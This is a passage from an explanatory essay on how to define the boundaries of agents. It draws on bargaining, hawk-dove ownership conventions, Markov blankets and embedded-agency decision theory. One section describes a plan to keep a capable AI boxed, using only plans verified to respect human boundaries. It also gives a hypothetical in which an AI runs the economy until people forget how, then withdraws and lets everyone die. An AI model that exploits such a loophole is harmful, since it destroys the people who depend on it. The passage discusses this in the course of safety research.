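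| adapts in pursuit of the goal | which changes in behaviour count | a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs |

The argument about goals is the most developed. We can describe the broken thermostat as aiming for 20 degrees, or a stone as aiming to roll downhill. A known result in reinforcement learning is that a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with anything a system does, because no behaviour then does better than any other. Behaviour alone therefore can't determine a goal, so researchers add a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

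A frame is the collection of all four commitments. Abel and colleagues don't define it formally, and they describe their argument as purely philosophical. They also leave open how to choose a frame.

They show that each judgement needs a commitment, but the commitment need not be arbitrary. They mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful, and suggest turning this into a rule for choosing frames by how well they predict. If one frame predicts much better than the others, an observer has a good reason to use it.

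Depending on a frame of reference also doesn't make something a matter of opinion. A passenger's speed may be zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, but physicists have a rule for converting one into the other. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency. Jiang's analysis comes closest, for a narrow class of learning programs.

### Finding the mouse by experiment

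Some of these commitments can be tested. *Discovering Agents* defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A stone that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

The mouse on the icy floor is an agent by this definition. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. By going right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

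0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it goes left. Now suppose that an experimenter puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten, and repeats the trial until the mouse has had time to learn. Going left now succeeds with probability 0.7, so the mouse changes sides. This is a *mechanism intervention*, which changes the rule that governs a variable, not just its value on one occasion.

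Two more experiments show what the mouse wants. In the first, the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse stops responding to changes in how slippery the ice is, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. In the second, the experimenter makes the cheese depend on the mouse's position again, but makes that position independent of the mouse's choice. The mouse stops responding to where the cheese is, which shows that it had responded because its choice could affect whether it got the cheese. An algorithm can use such results to label the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as a utility.

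Under five assumptions, the algorithm provably finds every decision and utility, and groups them correctly into agents. The assumptions are strong. For example, agents must maximise expected utility after every intervention, and the experimenter must be able to replace any mechanism with any deterministic rule.

In principle, this solves a problem with Zarncke's method, which merged agents that behaved alike. Two neighbours may have identical habits for years, but if an experimenter changes only what the first gets from the harvest and holds the second's behaviour fixed, the first's response shows whose decisions serve the first's interest in the harvest.

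The result still depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model includes the mouse's choice and position but not the cheese, the mouse appears to want to be on the right for its own sake. A thermostat is a harder case. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Abel and colleagues quote the published version of *Discovering Agents* as acknowledging that finding an agent is "relative to a frame", meaning a choice of variables.

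This dependence is limited. Two experimenters who use the same variables should get the same answer, and some choices of variables are better than others. Adding the cheese as a variable, for example, corrects a mistake about the mouse. The thermostat models with and without the designers are both right, but about different systems, so the choice between them depends on the purpose of the study.

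### Blankets on the map and blankets in the world

Markov blankets raise the same question about what belongs to the model and what belongs to the world. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that the literature has confused two ideas. A *Pearl blanket*, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a part of the model used for calculation. In a causal graph of the kind they use, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Someone who knows all of these can ignore the rest of the graph when predicting the variable. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a real boundary in the world between an agent and its surroundings.

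The knee-jerk reflex shows how a Pearl blanket can differ from what we would ordinarily call a boundary. A tap from a doctor's hammer can make neurons in the patient's spine fire and move the leg, and so can a command from the patient's brain. If we know that the neurons fired and that there was no tap, we can infer that the brain sent a command. The hammer is therefore in the Pearl blanket of the brain's command, although nobody would call it part of the patient's boundary. Treating the spinal neurons as the interior instead doesn't solve the problem, because someone else could move the leg by kicking it, and the kick would then be in the blanket for the same reason.

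A more detailed model changes the answer. The hammer stretches a tendon, which sends a signal to the spine. If we add this signal to the graph, the hammer is no longer in the blanket of the brain's command. We could keep adding causes closer to the brain, so the position of the blanket depends on the level of detail. Critch's definition avoids the problem of the shared effect because it predicts the next state from the present one instead of reasoning backwards from effects. It still depends on the level of detail and on someone's choice of interior.

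Bruineberg and colleagues find the same choices in a simulation that Friston published in 2013, in which particles in a "primordial soup" seem to organise themselves into something like a cell. Friston drew a graph of the particles' electrochemical influences, leaving out the Newtonian forces between them. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the interior and worked out their blanket, which surrounded them like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this arrangement unsurprising, since the particles affect only their near neighbours. Friston also had to choose the interior before working out the blanket, so he couldn't have used the blanket to identify which particles formed the agent.

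Bruineberg and colleagues describe two research programmes. In *inference with a model*, scientists use Markov blankets to simplify their own reasoning about a system. In *inference within a model*, one part of the network is supposed to be an agent that infers the state of the rest. The second programme could support conclusions about where agents really end, but only with the extra assumption that the network is more than a description. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that these philosophical conclusions would then rest on that assumption, not on the mathematics. They point to a 2019 paper in which Ramstead and others present blankets as a result of a system's own dynamics but also write of "placing our Markov blanket around *Homo sapiens*".

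Beck and Ramstead's later algorithm addresses part of this criticism, because it searches for the simplest description of the data and doesn't require anyone to choose the interior in advance. But the simplest description depends on what researchers have measured. Bruineberg and colleagues note that data from a brain scanner that records large groups of neurons can't support a model of single neurons.

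In one of the many published commentaries on the paper, a defender of realism replied that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to supply a single boundary, and that relying on further assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason to treat blankets as mere tools. Another commentator denied that there are two types of blanket, arguing that the differences come from the model behind the blanket and that under some conditions we can interpret the blanket as a physical boundary.

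The realist makes a good point that a cell, a person and a household can all have real boundaries, and that having several to choose from doesn't make any of them imaginary. But this reply gives up the idea of one right place to draw the line. A bargaining theorist still has to decide whether the parties to a deal are people or households, and identifying Markov blankets doesn't answer that question.

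### When the neighbours use different boundaries

To set the disagreement point in Critch's proposal, the parties only need a boundary that both of them use and that neither can move just by judging differently. It doesn't have to be the one true boundary, so dependence on a frame doesn't defeat the proposal.

Suppose the neighbours disagree about the well. The first thinks it lies inside their own boundary, calculates d = (3, 1) and claims 6 units of the harvest. The second thinks it is shared, calculates d = (2, 2) and claims 5. Together they claim 11 units when there are only 10. If they both used the same boundary, whichever of the two it was, they would agree on a split.

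A boundary that both parties use can be set entirely by convention. Critch imagines an employee who wants to hug his boss in a culture with a norm against touching people without their consent. The boss's personal space extends as far as the norm requires, and a visitor from elsewhere might not notice it. But the employee and the boss both know it is there, and the employee can't remove it by deciding it doesn't exist. This boundary depends on the culture but still meets Critch's condition. It stops being useful if the two come from cultures with different norms and each insists on their own.

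Finding a common frame is harder for negotiators than for scientists. A programmer gains nothing by counting the shrinking of a picture on one side of the boundary rather than the other, but the first neighbour gains a whole unit of food if both accept that the well is inside their boundary. The choice of space can also affect what each neighbour gets. If the space includes sound as well as land, loud music from the second neighbour's stereo counts as a violation, and the second neighbour loses the quarter of a unit they would have gained by threatening to play it.

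But the neighbours don't always need the same frame. They may disagree about whether the fence belongs to one of them or to both, as long as this doesn't affect what either can get without a deal. They can sometimes even disagree about d. If the gardens are outside options, which the neighbours can use only after ending the talks for good, the split is 5–5 whether d is (3, 1) or (2, 2).

A bargaining theorist could borrow Jiang's approach and check whether the agreement is the same for every boundary that the parties might reasonably defend. With outside options, the neighbours' two boundaries lead to the same agreement, so the neighbours can divide the harvest without settling who has the well. If they eat from their gardens while they talk, the two boundaries lead to different splits, 6–4 and 5–5, so they first have to settle who has the well.

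## Do agents come to respect each other's boundaries?

A boundary protects what each side gets without a deal only if both sides respect it. Critch conjectured that they usually will, because standard ways of respecting boundaries tend to emerge in almost any colony of living systems. He also called the norm of respecting boundaries non-arbitrary. Driving on the left, by contrast, is an arbitrary norm, since driving on the right would work just as well. Critch labelled his conjecture speculation and said he thought there was a theorem behind it, but he didn't state the theorem.

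His reason was that he had defined boundaries in terms of mutual information and causation, which agents with different goals can all understand. He argued that agents are more likely to reach general agreement on a preference they can express in such shared terms than on an idiosyncratic one. He called respect for boundaries a "Schelling" concept, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating by choosing whatever stands out. If Ann and Ben lose each other in a park with one fountain, for example, both may go to the fountain.

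Critch's main example of such a norm was the Belmont Report, which tells American scientists to respect the autonomy of the people they experiment on. It shows that a large institution can adopt the norm. But people wrote the report on purpose, so it is weak evidence that the norm emerges without anyone planning it.

### Crossing a boundary and violating it

An agent can cross another's boundary and still respect it. Critch counted an exchange of DNA between two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, as a boundary *crossing*. It would be a *violation* only if it went against the decision rule of the paramecium whose membrane was crossed. If Alex pierced Bailey's closed membrane, the same DNA might end up in the same place, but Alex would have violated Bailey's boundary.

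Surgery is a similar case. In the comments on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), a reader objected that a surgeon is right to intrude into a patient's body. The compiler replied that there is no conflict if the patient has consented. An unconscious patient is a harder case, because they can't consent. The reader also suggested that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right. The compiler wondered whether the theory should then aim for the fewest violations overall, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism. Aiming for the fewest violations would also require a way to compare them, which Critch's definition doesn't provide.

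Critch and the researcher known as davidad hope to use respect for boundaries as a safety condition for AI. Davidad's plan is to keep a very capable AI system in a box and use only the plans it produces that can be verified to leave people's boundaries intact. He thought this could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics, but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. The reader who raised the surgeon case pointed out that an AI system could run the whole economy until people had forgotten how, then stop and let everyone die without intruding on anyone. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a 2024 dialogue, davidad said that Critch's fuller idea of "boundary protocols" would be better than his own if it worked, but that he couldn't yet see how to work out the mathematics.

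### Hawks, doves and owners

Biologists have studied a simpler version of Critch's question. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) asked when two animals will settle a dispute without a fight. We can apply their model to villagers who meet in pairs at a berry bush worth 4 units of food. A *hawk* fights until one villager retreats or gets hurt. A *dove* shows that it wants the berries but leaves if the other villager fights. Getting injured is as bad as losing 6 units of food.

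When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 6, for an average of −1. When two doves meet, each has an even chance of getting the berries, for an average of 2. The table gives the payoff to the villager on the left.

| | Other is a hawk | Other is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once everyone follows it, a few individuals who try something else do worse. Let E(I, J) be the payoff to strategy I against strategy J. Then I is stable if, for every alternative J, either

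- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

Among animals, natural selection spreads the strategies that do well. Villagers might instead copy whoever is eating best.

Neither a village of only hawks nor one of only doves is stable here. A lone hawk among doves earns 4 while the doves earn 2, and a lone dove among hawks earns 0 while the hawks earn −1. If a fraction p of the villagers are hawks, a hawk earns 4 − 5p on average and a dove earns 2 − 2p. These are equal when p = 2/3, the prize divided by the cost of injury, and everyone then earns 2/3. This mixture is stable as long as the villagers cannot tell their roles apart.

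Now suppose the two villagers never arrive at the bush at the same time, and both know who got there first. Each is first half the time. We call the first to arrive the owner and the second the intruder. Suppose also that everyone follows the rule "owner keeps", which means playing hawk as the owner and dove as the intruder. Nobody fights, and each villager gets the berries half the time. The next table shows how different strategies do in this village.

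| Strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner keeps | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Hawk | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Dove | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Intruder takes | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |

"Owner keeps" is stable because every alternative earns less than 2 against it. It can also spread when only a few people follow it. In a village with the mixture of hawks and doves, these few earn 2/3 against the rest of the village, like everyone else. But they earn 2 when they meet each other, while the mixed strategy earns only 4/3 against them.

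So far this supports Critch. The villagers have no government and don't care about each other, yet they come to respect ownership, which makes them three times better off. The economist Robert Sugden later used the same kind of game to explain how people could come to respect property without a state.

The strategy in the last row, "intruder takes", means playing dove as the owner and hawk as the intruder, so whoever arrives second gets the berries. Swapping the labels "owner" and "intruder" in the table gives the payoffs in a village where everyone does this. Everyone earns 2, while a hawk would earn 1.5, a dove 1, and someone who follows "owner keeps" 0.5. This convention is exactly as stable as "owner keeps" and spreads just as easily. Maynard Smith and Parker found the same pair of conventions in contests where the rivals can only wait for each other to give up. Respect for ownership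 is therefore arbitrary in this model, in the same sense as driving on the left.

Clear boundaries, which Critch relied on, help people follow a convention about them but don't determine what the convention is, so they don't break the tie. The villagers can avoid fights only if they agree about who owns the bush. If in one meeting out of ten both think they are the owner, they fight, and the average payoff falls from 2 to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7. But "intruder takes" relies on the same information, since a villager has to know who the owner is to displace them. Sugden, like Critch, drew on Schelling's work, and thought that favouring the person in possession stands out as a way to settle disputes. That may well be true of people, but because it is a claim about what people notice, it would need separate support for paramecia.

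Both conventions also depend on injury doing more harm than the prize does good. If the berries are worth 8 and an injury takes away 6, two hawks who fight earn (8 − 6)/2 = 1 each on average. A hawk in a village of "owner keeps" then earns 4.5 while everyone else earns 4, so the convention does not last. This is a serious limit on Critch's conjecture. For example, a fox that catches a rabbit gets a large prize at little risk of injury, and no norm of respect has emerged between foxes and rabbits.

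### Why owners usually win

*Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* says that "intruder takes" is almost nonexistent in nature and that the basic game can't explain why. One possible explanation is that the owner has more to gain, since an animal that has explored its territory and built a nest there loses more by leaving than a newcomer would gain by moving in.

Suppose the berries are worth 5 to the owner, who has tended the bush, and 3 to the intruder. A fight is now worth −0.5 to the owner and −1.5 to the intruder. Both conventions are still stable, because neither side would start a fight that the other is certain to join, but one is now easier to reach. In a village where two-thirds of people play hawk in either role, an owner earns 4/3 by playing hawk and 5/6 by playing dove, while an intruder earns 0 by playing hawk and 0.5 by playing dove. Owners therefore learn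 to fight and intruders learn to retreat, and the village settles on "owner keeps". Maynard Smith and Parker proved a similar result for contests decided by who waits longer.

Where the inside of a boundary is worth more to the agent it belongs to than to others, that difference is a better reason than clarity for calling the norm of respecting the boundary non-arbitrary. The inside of a paramecium, for example, is usually worth far more to that paramecium than to another one passing by. The reason is weaker for a fence or a national border, since a well on one side is worth as much to one neighbour as to the other.

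Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, tried to explain respect for ownership without assuming that rivals differ in fighting ability or in how much a territory is worth to them. They objected that the simple hawk-dove game holds the value of the territory and the harm from fighting constant. If fights are common, a territory is worth less, because its owner will soon face another challenge. Fights also kill rivals, which leaves more empty territories for animals that wait.

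In their model, owners have one offspring per unit of time and *floaters*, the animals without a territory, have none. A floater can wait for an owner to die or challenge a living one. The number of floaters per territory settles at

n = (1 − m)/(k + vdxy).

Here m and k are the rates at which owners and floaters die from causes other than fighting, v is how often a floater visits an occupied territory, and d is the chance that losing a fight is fatal. An owner is willing to fight with probability x, and a floater with probability y.

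Suppose m = 0.6, k = 0.2, v = 0.2 and d = 1, meaning that losing a fight is always fatal. Every animal is born a floater and the population is stable, so a floater can expect to have exactly one offspring in its lifetime. From this we can calculate how many offspring an owner can expect. A fight is worth half as much as a territory, because each side is equally likely to win the territory or die.

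| Population | Floaters per territory | Value of a territory | Value of a fight | Value of backing off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone fights | 1 | 1.43 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Owner keeps | 2 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Intruder takes | 2 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 1 |

Backing off is better than fighting in every row, so universal fighting is unstable and both conventions are stable. The table shows that "intruder takes" makes a territory less valuable, which gives owners less reason to fight for it. The convention therefore doesn't undermine itself in the way Maynard Smith had suggested, by leaving animals too busy displacing each other to breed. Kokko and colleagues proved more generally that whenever complete respect for owners is stable in their model, "intruder takes" is too.

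Their case for respect depends on where evolution starts. They thought the population most plausibly began with everyone fighting, and calculated numerically how it would change. Most likely, owners would end up always defending their territories, and floaters would challenge them only sometimes or never. Differences in fighting ability strengthened this result. But a population that somehow began with "intruder takes" could stay there, so respect is not the only norm that could last.

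In the model, some populations never stop fighting when floaters die young and rarely come across a territory, while owners live long and fights are not very dangerous. Kokko and colleagues call such floaters "desperadoes". A villager with no garden, and no prospect of getting one, would likewise have little reason to respect other people's fences. Respect for boundaries can therefore depend on how they divide things up, which Critch's conjecture leaves out.

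### What happens in the field

Kokko and colleagues list species from sea urchins to mammals in which the first to arrive has an advantage. It is harder to show that the advantage comes from a convention, because owners are often stronger or value the territory more. A butterfly that has been basking in a patch of sunlight, for example, may win simply because it is warmer than its rival. Kokko and colleagues reviewed the experiments and considered the evidence inconclusive, partly because many experiments can't separate an animal's motivation to fight from the outcome of the contest.

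The evidence on whether speckled wood butterflies respect ownership has changed. Males wait for females in pools of sunlight on the forest floor. *Game theory in biology* describes an experimenter who netted the owner of a sunspot, waited until another male had settled there, and released the first. The new owner won every time, after a brief encounter. This looked like a pure convention, since the first male retreated from a place he had just been defending. But in later field observations, when an owner left and another male moved in, the original owner usually won the sunspot back after a contest in the air. *Zebra Spiders May Use Uncorrelated Asymmetries to Settle Contests* gives another possible example of animals settling contests by convention.

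The two butterfly results also show that the rule "owner keeps" is incomplete until we know who counts as the owner. In the experiment, the owner was the male who was there at the time. In the later observations, it could have been the male who had been there before. The neighbours have the same problem if one used the well for years and the other has just fenced it off.

### Leaving the table

People can also leave a group whose norms they dislike. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* illustrates this with poker players who trick others into revealing information, for example by pretending to match a bet without putting in all the money. If the table tolerates this, honest players should find another one. The post concludes that groups that respect boundaries will attract members and outcompete the rest, as cooperative groups can in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

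This explains why people might avoid a village of hawks, where everyone earns −1. It gives them no reason to prefer "owner keeps" to "intruder takes", since they earn 2 under either rule. They would have a reason if they could improve the bushes. Suppose a day of pruning takes effort worth 1 unit to the owner and makes the berries worth 2 units more. Under "owner keeps", the owner gains a net 1 unit by pruning. Under "intruder takes", the next person to arrive gets the extra berries, so nobody prunes. Villagers who are free to move would choose the village that respects owners.

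The argument also depends on some way to keep cheats out. When a cheat's victims leave, the cheat can follow them to their next group, and probably will, because there is more to gain there.

### Are boundaries only a means to an end?

A commenter on Critch's definition thought he should have started by asking which boundaries would work best for a given situation and goal, instead of taking the boundaries as fixed and asking how to coordinate around them. Boundaries are so useful for coordination, the commenter argued, that people have come to treat them as ends in themselves and become lonely as a result, like drivers so used to their cars that they never get out. Critch had described organisms that open their boundaries as doing something "funky", but the commenter saw opening up as normal. Two people locked in a tiny closet, for example, can't keep any personal space and have to get along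 without it.

One reply was that personal space isn't a boundary in this sense, because boundaries are not things that people set. But this doesn't fit Critch's own example of the boss, whose personal space depends on the local norm.

The berry game suggests that each side is partly right. The villagers don't choose who reaches the bush first, and a convention about owners couldn't begin unless they could already tell who did, so in that sense the boundary comes before the coordination. But they could have used some other visible difference to settle their disputes. Kokko and colleagues give the example of a rule that whichever animal is facing the sun backs down. Coordination therefore determines which differences people respect as boundaries, even when it doesn't create the differences themselves.

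The payoffs also support the commenter's larger point. Two doves average 2 units each, the same as two villagers who respect ownership. Sharing fails only because a hawk can exploit it, earning 4 to the dove's 0. For a similar reason, a population in which nobody fights is never stable in the model of floaters and territories. Respect for ownership produces no more food than sharing does, but it is valuable here because it persists when hawks appear. Two neighbours who already trust each other, or who have signed a contract that a court will enforce, could take down the fence between them and lose nothing.

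## What remains of the boundary when the agent is part of the world it models?

The boundary between an agent and its environment is hard to remove because the standard theories use it to define what a choice is. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the difficulty with two characters in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He can hold in his mind every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clear input and output channels, she is smaller than the world, and she is made of the same materials as everything else in it. She can also think about herself and change herself.

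Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei *dualistic* and agents like Emmy *embedded*. Their model of a dualistic agent is AIXI, an ideal learner defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment a computer program could generate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer program could generate AIXI itself, so it never appears in the environments it considers.

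For Alexei, the game is a function from button presses to pictures, so he can compare what different presses would produce. Savage's acts and the rows of a Cartesian frame work the same way. But Emmy's choice is a fact about the world that contains her, and only one choice ever happens. She has no such function for working out what would happen if she chose differently.

### Five dollars or ten

Suppose an agent must take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and wants only money. Jeffrey's theory, which subjective naturalists favour because it treats the agent as part of nature, evaluates each act using probabilities conditional on that act. If the agent knows its own program, it may work out that it will take the ten. Its probability of taking the five is then 0, so the probability of any result given that it takes the five is 0/0, which is undefined.

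An ideal Bayesian reasoner gives probability 1 to every logical truth, and it is a logical truth that a given deterministic program produces the output it does. So a reasoner that knows its own program also knows what it will do, and can't follow Spohn and Levi's rule that an agent should not assign probabilities to its own acts.

Demski and Garrabrant then try logic instead of probability. Their agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If the agent searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the five, even though the world pays out whatever the agent takes and it seems that no such proof should exist.

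Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent eventually finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the five.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the world pays out 5. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its first part is false, and the agent doesn't take the ten.
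3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own proof system can establish this.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
5. So P does have a proof, and the agent takes the five.

The agent's logic is valid, but P is true only because the agent acted on it. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More time to think doesn't prevent this, because the agent needs plenty of time to find such a proof.

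They admit to cheating slightly by having this agent take the ten by default and the five only when it finds a proof. An agent that acted on the shortest proof of any kind would also take the ten here. But if the world's program were harder to predict, the shortest proof could again be spurious.

Uncertainty prevents the division by zero but doesn't guarantee sensible answers. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that it will take the five. It also thinks that if it takes the ten, there is a 90 per cent chance that a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits and it will lose the money. Taking the ten is then worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, so the agent takes the five and never finds out what would have happened if it had taken the ten.

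An agent could learn the results of actions it would not otherwise take by sometimes acting at random, but a random act can have different results from the same act done on purpose. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can tell what kind of person would steal. A random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, while an applicant who was disposed to steal would not get the job. An agent that learned only from random thefts would therefore conclude that stealing is worthwhile.

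People have no trouble taking the ten, and anyone outside the problem can see which program does well. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an outsider who tries one program after another has "already carved the universe" into an agent and the rest, and making that division is most of the problem. In the bargaining examples, the boundary determined what each party could get. Here its role is more basic, because without it the agent has no clear way to compare its options.

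### The world computes the agent

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) defined a measure of success for an agent with no fixed boundary. They started from the usual model, in which the agent runs on its own computer outside the world, sends out actions and receives observations. They first moved the agent's program and memory into the world. At each step the agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines which program it gets.

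If the environment has access to the agent's program, then for any agent there is an environment that gives that agent no reward and every other agent full reward. No learner can therefore do as well as every other learner in all environments, even in the long run. If the program were private, the environment's responses could depend on it only through the agent's actions.

Orseau and Ring then let the environment carry out the agent's computations as well. Actions and observations no longer need symbols of their own, because both are just changes to the agent's program. All that remains is a sequence of programs π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, with the value

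V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

The sum runs over every program that could come next. ρ is the probability that the world produces that program, u is the utility of the sequence so far, and γₜ is the weight given to step t. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value within a fixed limit on length in bits.

One of their examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to the states of their neighbours. The initial program is a square of cells containing a pattern called the heart, and utility is 1 for every step the heart survives. If we leave out the weights γ and suppose the heart survives each step with probability p, the formula becomes V = p × (1 + V), so V = p/(1 − p). If the program protects the heart well enough that p = 0.9, the heart survives 9 more steps on average, compared with only 1 when p = 0.5.

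The formula doesn't require the agent to stay in its square. Orseau and Ring write that the boundary "may quickly blur or disappear" once the grid starts to run. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and πₜ is then only a window onto the part of the world that the utility function measures, which could even be the whole grid.

They also accept that such an agent doesn't really choose, since the environment computes its choices. The programmers who write π₁ do the real choosing, although they are part of the world too. In Savage's terms, the programmers' acts are the possible initial programs, and the length limit determines which acts are available. The theory therefore still has a boundary, but it is now around the programmers rather than the agent.

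Demski and Garrabrant similarly object that the measure relies on a kind of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it. Emmy can't step outside her world to do this.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls the framework elegant but objects that it provides no way to calculate or learn ρ, the probabilities of what the world will do. Orseau and Ring themselves wrote that they "greatly lack insight" into ρ. Hibbard attributes the problem to the framework's lack of any assumption about what the agent observes. This is a serious drawback of removing the boundary, because a learner needs some distinction between what it observes and what it doesn't. Hibbard's own proposal retains actions and observations, and the agent learns an approximate model of itself from its history.

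An embedded agent that reasons about itself can also go wrong in new ways. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarises work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that treat their future selves as an ordinary part of the environment. In one logic-based model, a naive agent can put off an important task for ever, for example by reasoning each day that its future self will do it. Orseau and Ring avoid the problem by comparing programs only by their outcomes, whether or not the programs reason about themselves. Programmers can use this comparison to identify the best program, but it doesn't explain how an agent should reason.

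### A prior over whole universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) keeps the input and output channels but has the agent predict itself as well as its environment. Instead of the usual Bayesian prior over possible environments, the agent starts with a prior (a set of initial probabilities) over *universes*, each of which generates both the agent's actions and everything it perceives.

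If h is the history so far and a is the next action, the agent predicts its next perception e with

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a).

Here λ is a universe and w is the probability the agent assigns to it. An ordinary learner would use w(λ | h), because its own action provides no new evidence about which environment it is in. This agent treats its action as evidence about which universe it is in. Its *embedded best response* is the policy with the highest expected reward according to these predictions.

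Meulemans and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. The table gives the payoff to the agent on the left.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the agent thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability q. Cooperating is worth 2q, and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q. The agent should cooperate if q is above 3/4, and q is 1 if the other player is an exact copy. But if the agent thinks the other player will cooperate with some probability r regardless of what the agent does, cooperating is worth 2r and defecting is worth 1 + 2r, so the agent should always defect.

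The boundary between the two players is in the same place in both calculations, which differ only in how independent the two sides are. Meulemans and colleagues measure the dependence by the mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment under the prior. If q is 0.9 and the agent thinks it is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. They prove that an embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary one if the mutual information is zero for every universe.

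They also argue against treating independence as a neutral starting point. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs, so a prior that favours simple universes gives more weight to those in which agents resemble each other. They prove that under a universal prior of this kind, the agent's policy is always informative about its environment.

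Causal decision theorists will object that the agent's choice doesn't affect what its copy does. Meulemans and colleagues use the evidential rule because it allows new forms of cooperation and because it fits current AI models, which predict from observed data and can't easily represent interventions. The first reason will not persuade anyone who thinks that defecting is the rational choice. Meulemans and colleagues set aside functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were settling what every copy of its decision procedure does, partly because it is hard to formalise in their setting.

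### Embedded equilibria

Two copies that cooperate are not in a Nash equilibrium, because either could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting while the other still cooperated. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best one given how similar the agents actually are and a shared method for working out what would happen if one of them acted differently. This definition doesn't assume that the others would act as before, so mutual cooperation between copies can be an embedded equilibrium.

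In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy only has to be best according to that agent's own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. The main theorem on behaviour covers repeated games. It requires each agent's prior to have a *grain of truth*, meaning that the prior gives some weight to the actual universe, with the agent in it. Each agent must also have a *grain of uncertainty*, so that no action ever has probability zero. Play then converges to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, but it approaches an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions.

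A grain of truth is hard to guarantee. If a theorist adds agent A's policy to agent B's list of possibilities, B's best policy may change. The theorist then has to add B's new policy to A's list, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues prove that priors with a grain of truth exist, using idealised predictors that can make consistent predictions about programs that use those same predictors.

The grain of uncertainty removes the 0/0 from the choice between five and ten dollars, but not the cosmic-ray problem. An agent that takes the five every day and expects to receive 5 is right every day, and the convergence theorem doesn't require it to be right about the ten, which it never takes. Agents in the repeated games know the payoffs and would not make this mistake, but they could still be wrong about how others would respond to a move they never try.

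A causal version of the theory would avoid the mistake, because the agent would not treat taking the ten as evidence of damage. But each universe would then have to specify what happens after actions the agent never takes in that universe. The modeller would first have to divide every universe into a policy and an environment, which is the division Demski and Garrabrant described.

### Neighbours who think alike

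Dependence between choices could partly replace a fence. Suppose two equally strong neighbours fail to agree on the harvest and neither can make a binding threat. Each has 2 units of food at home and can take 1 unit from the other by raiding. If both raid, they trample the gardens and each ends up with 1.5.

If each thinks the other will make the same choice with probability q, staying at home is worth 2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + q, and raiding is worth 1.5q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 1.5q. Staying at home is better if q is above 0.8, so the disagreement point is (2, 2) in that case and (1.5, 1.5) otherwise, although there is no fence in either case.

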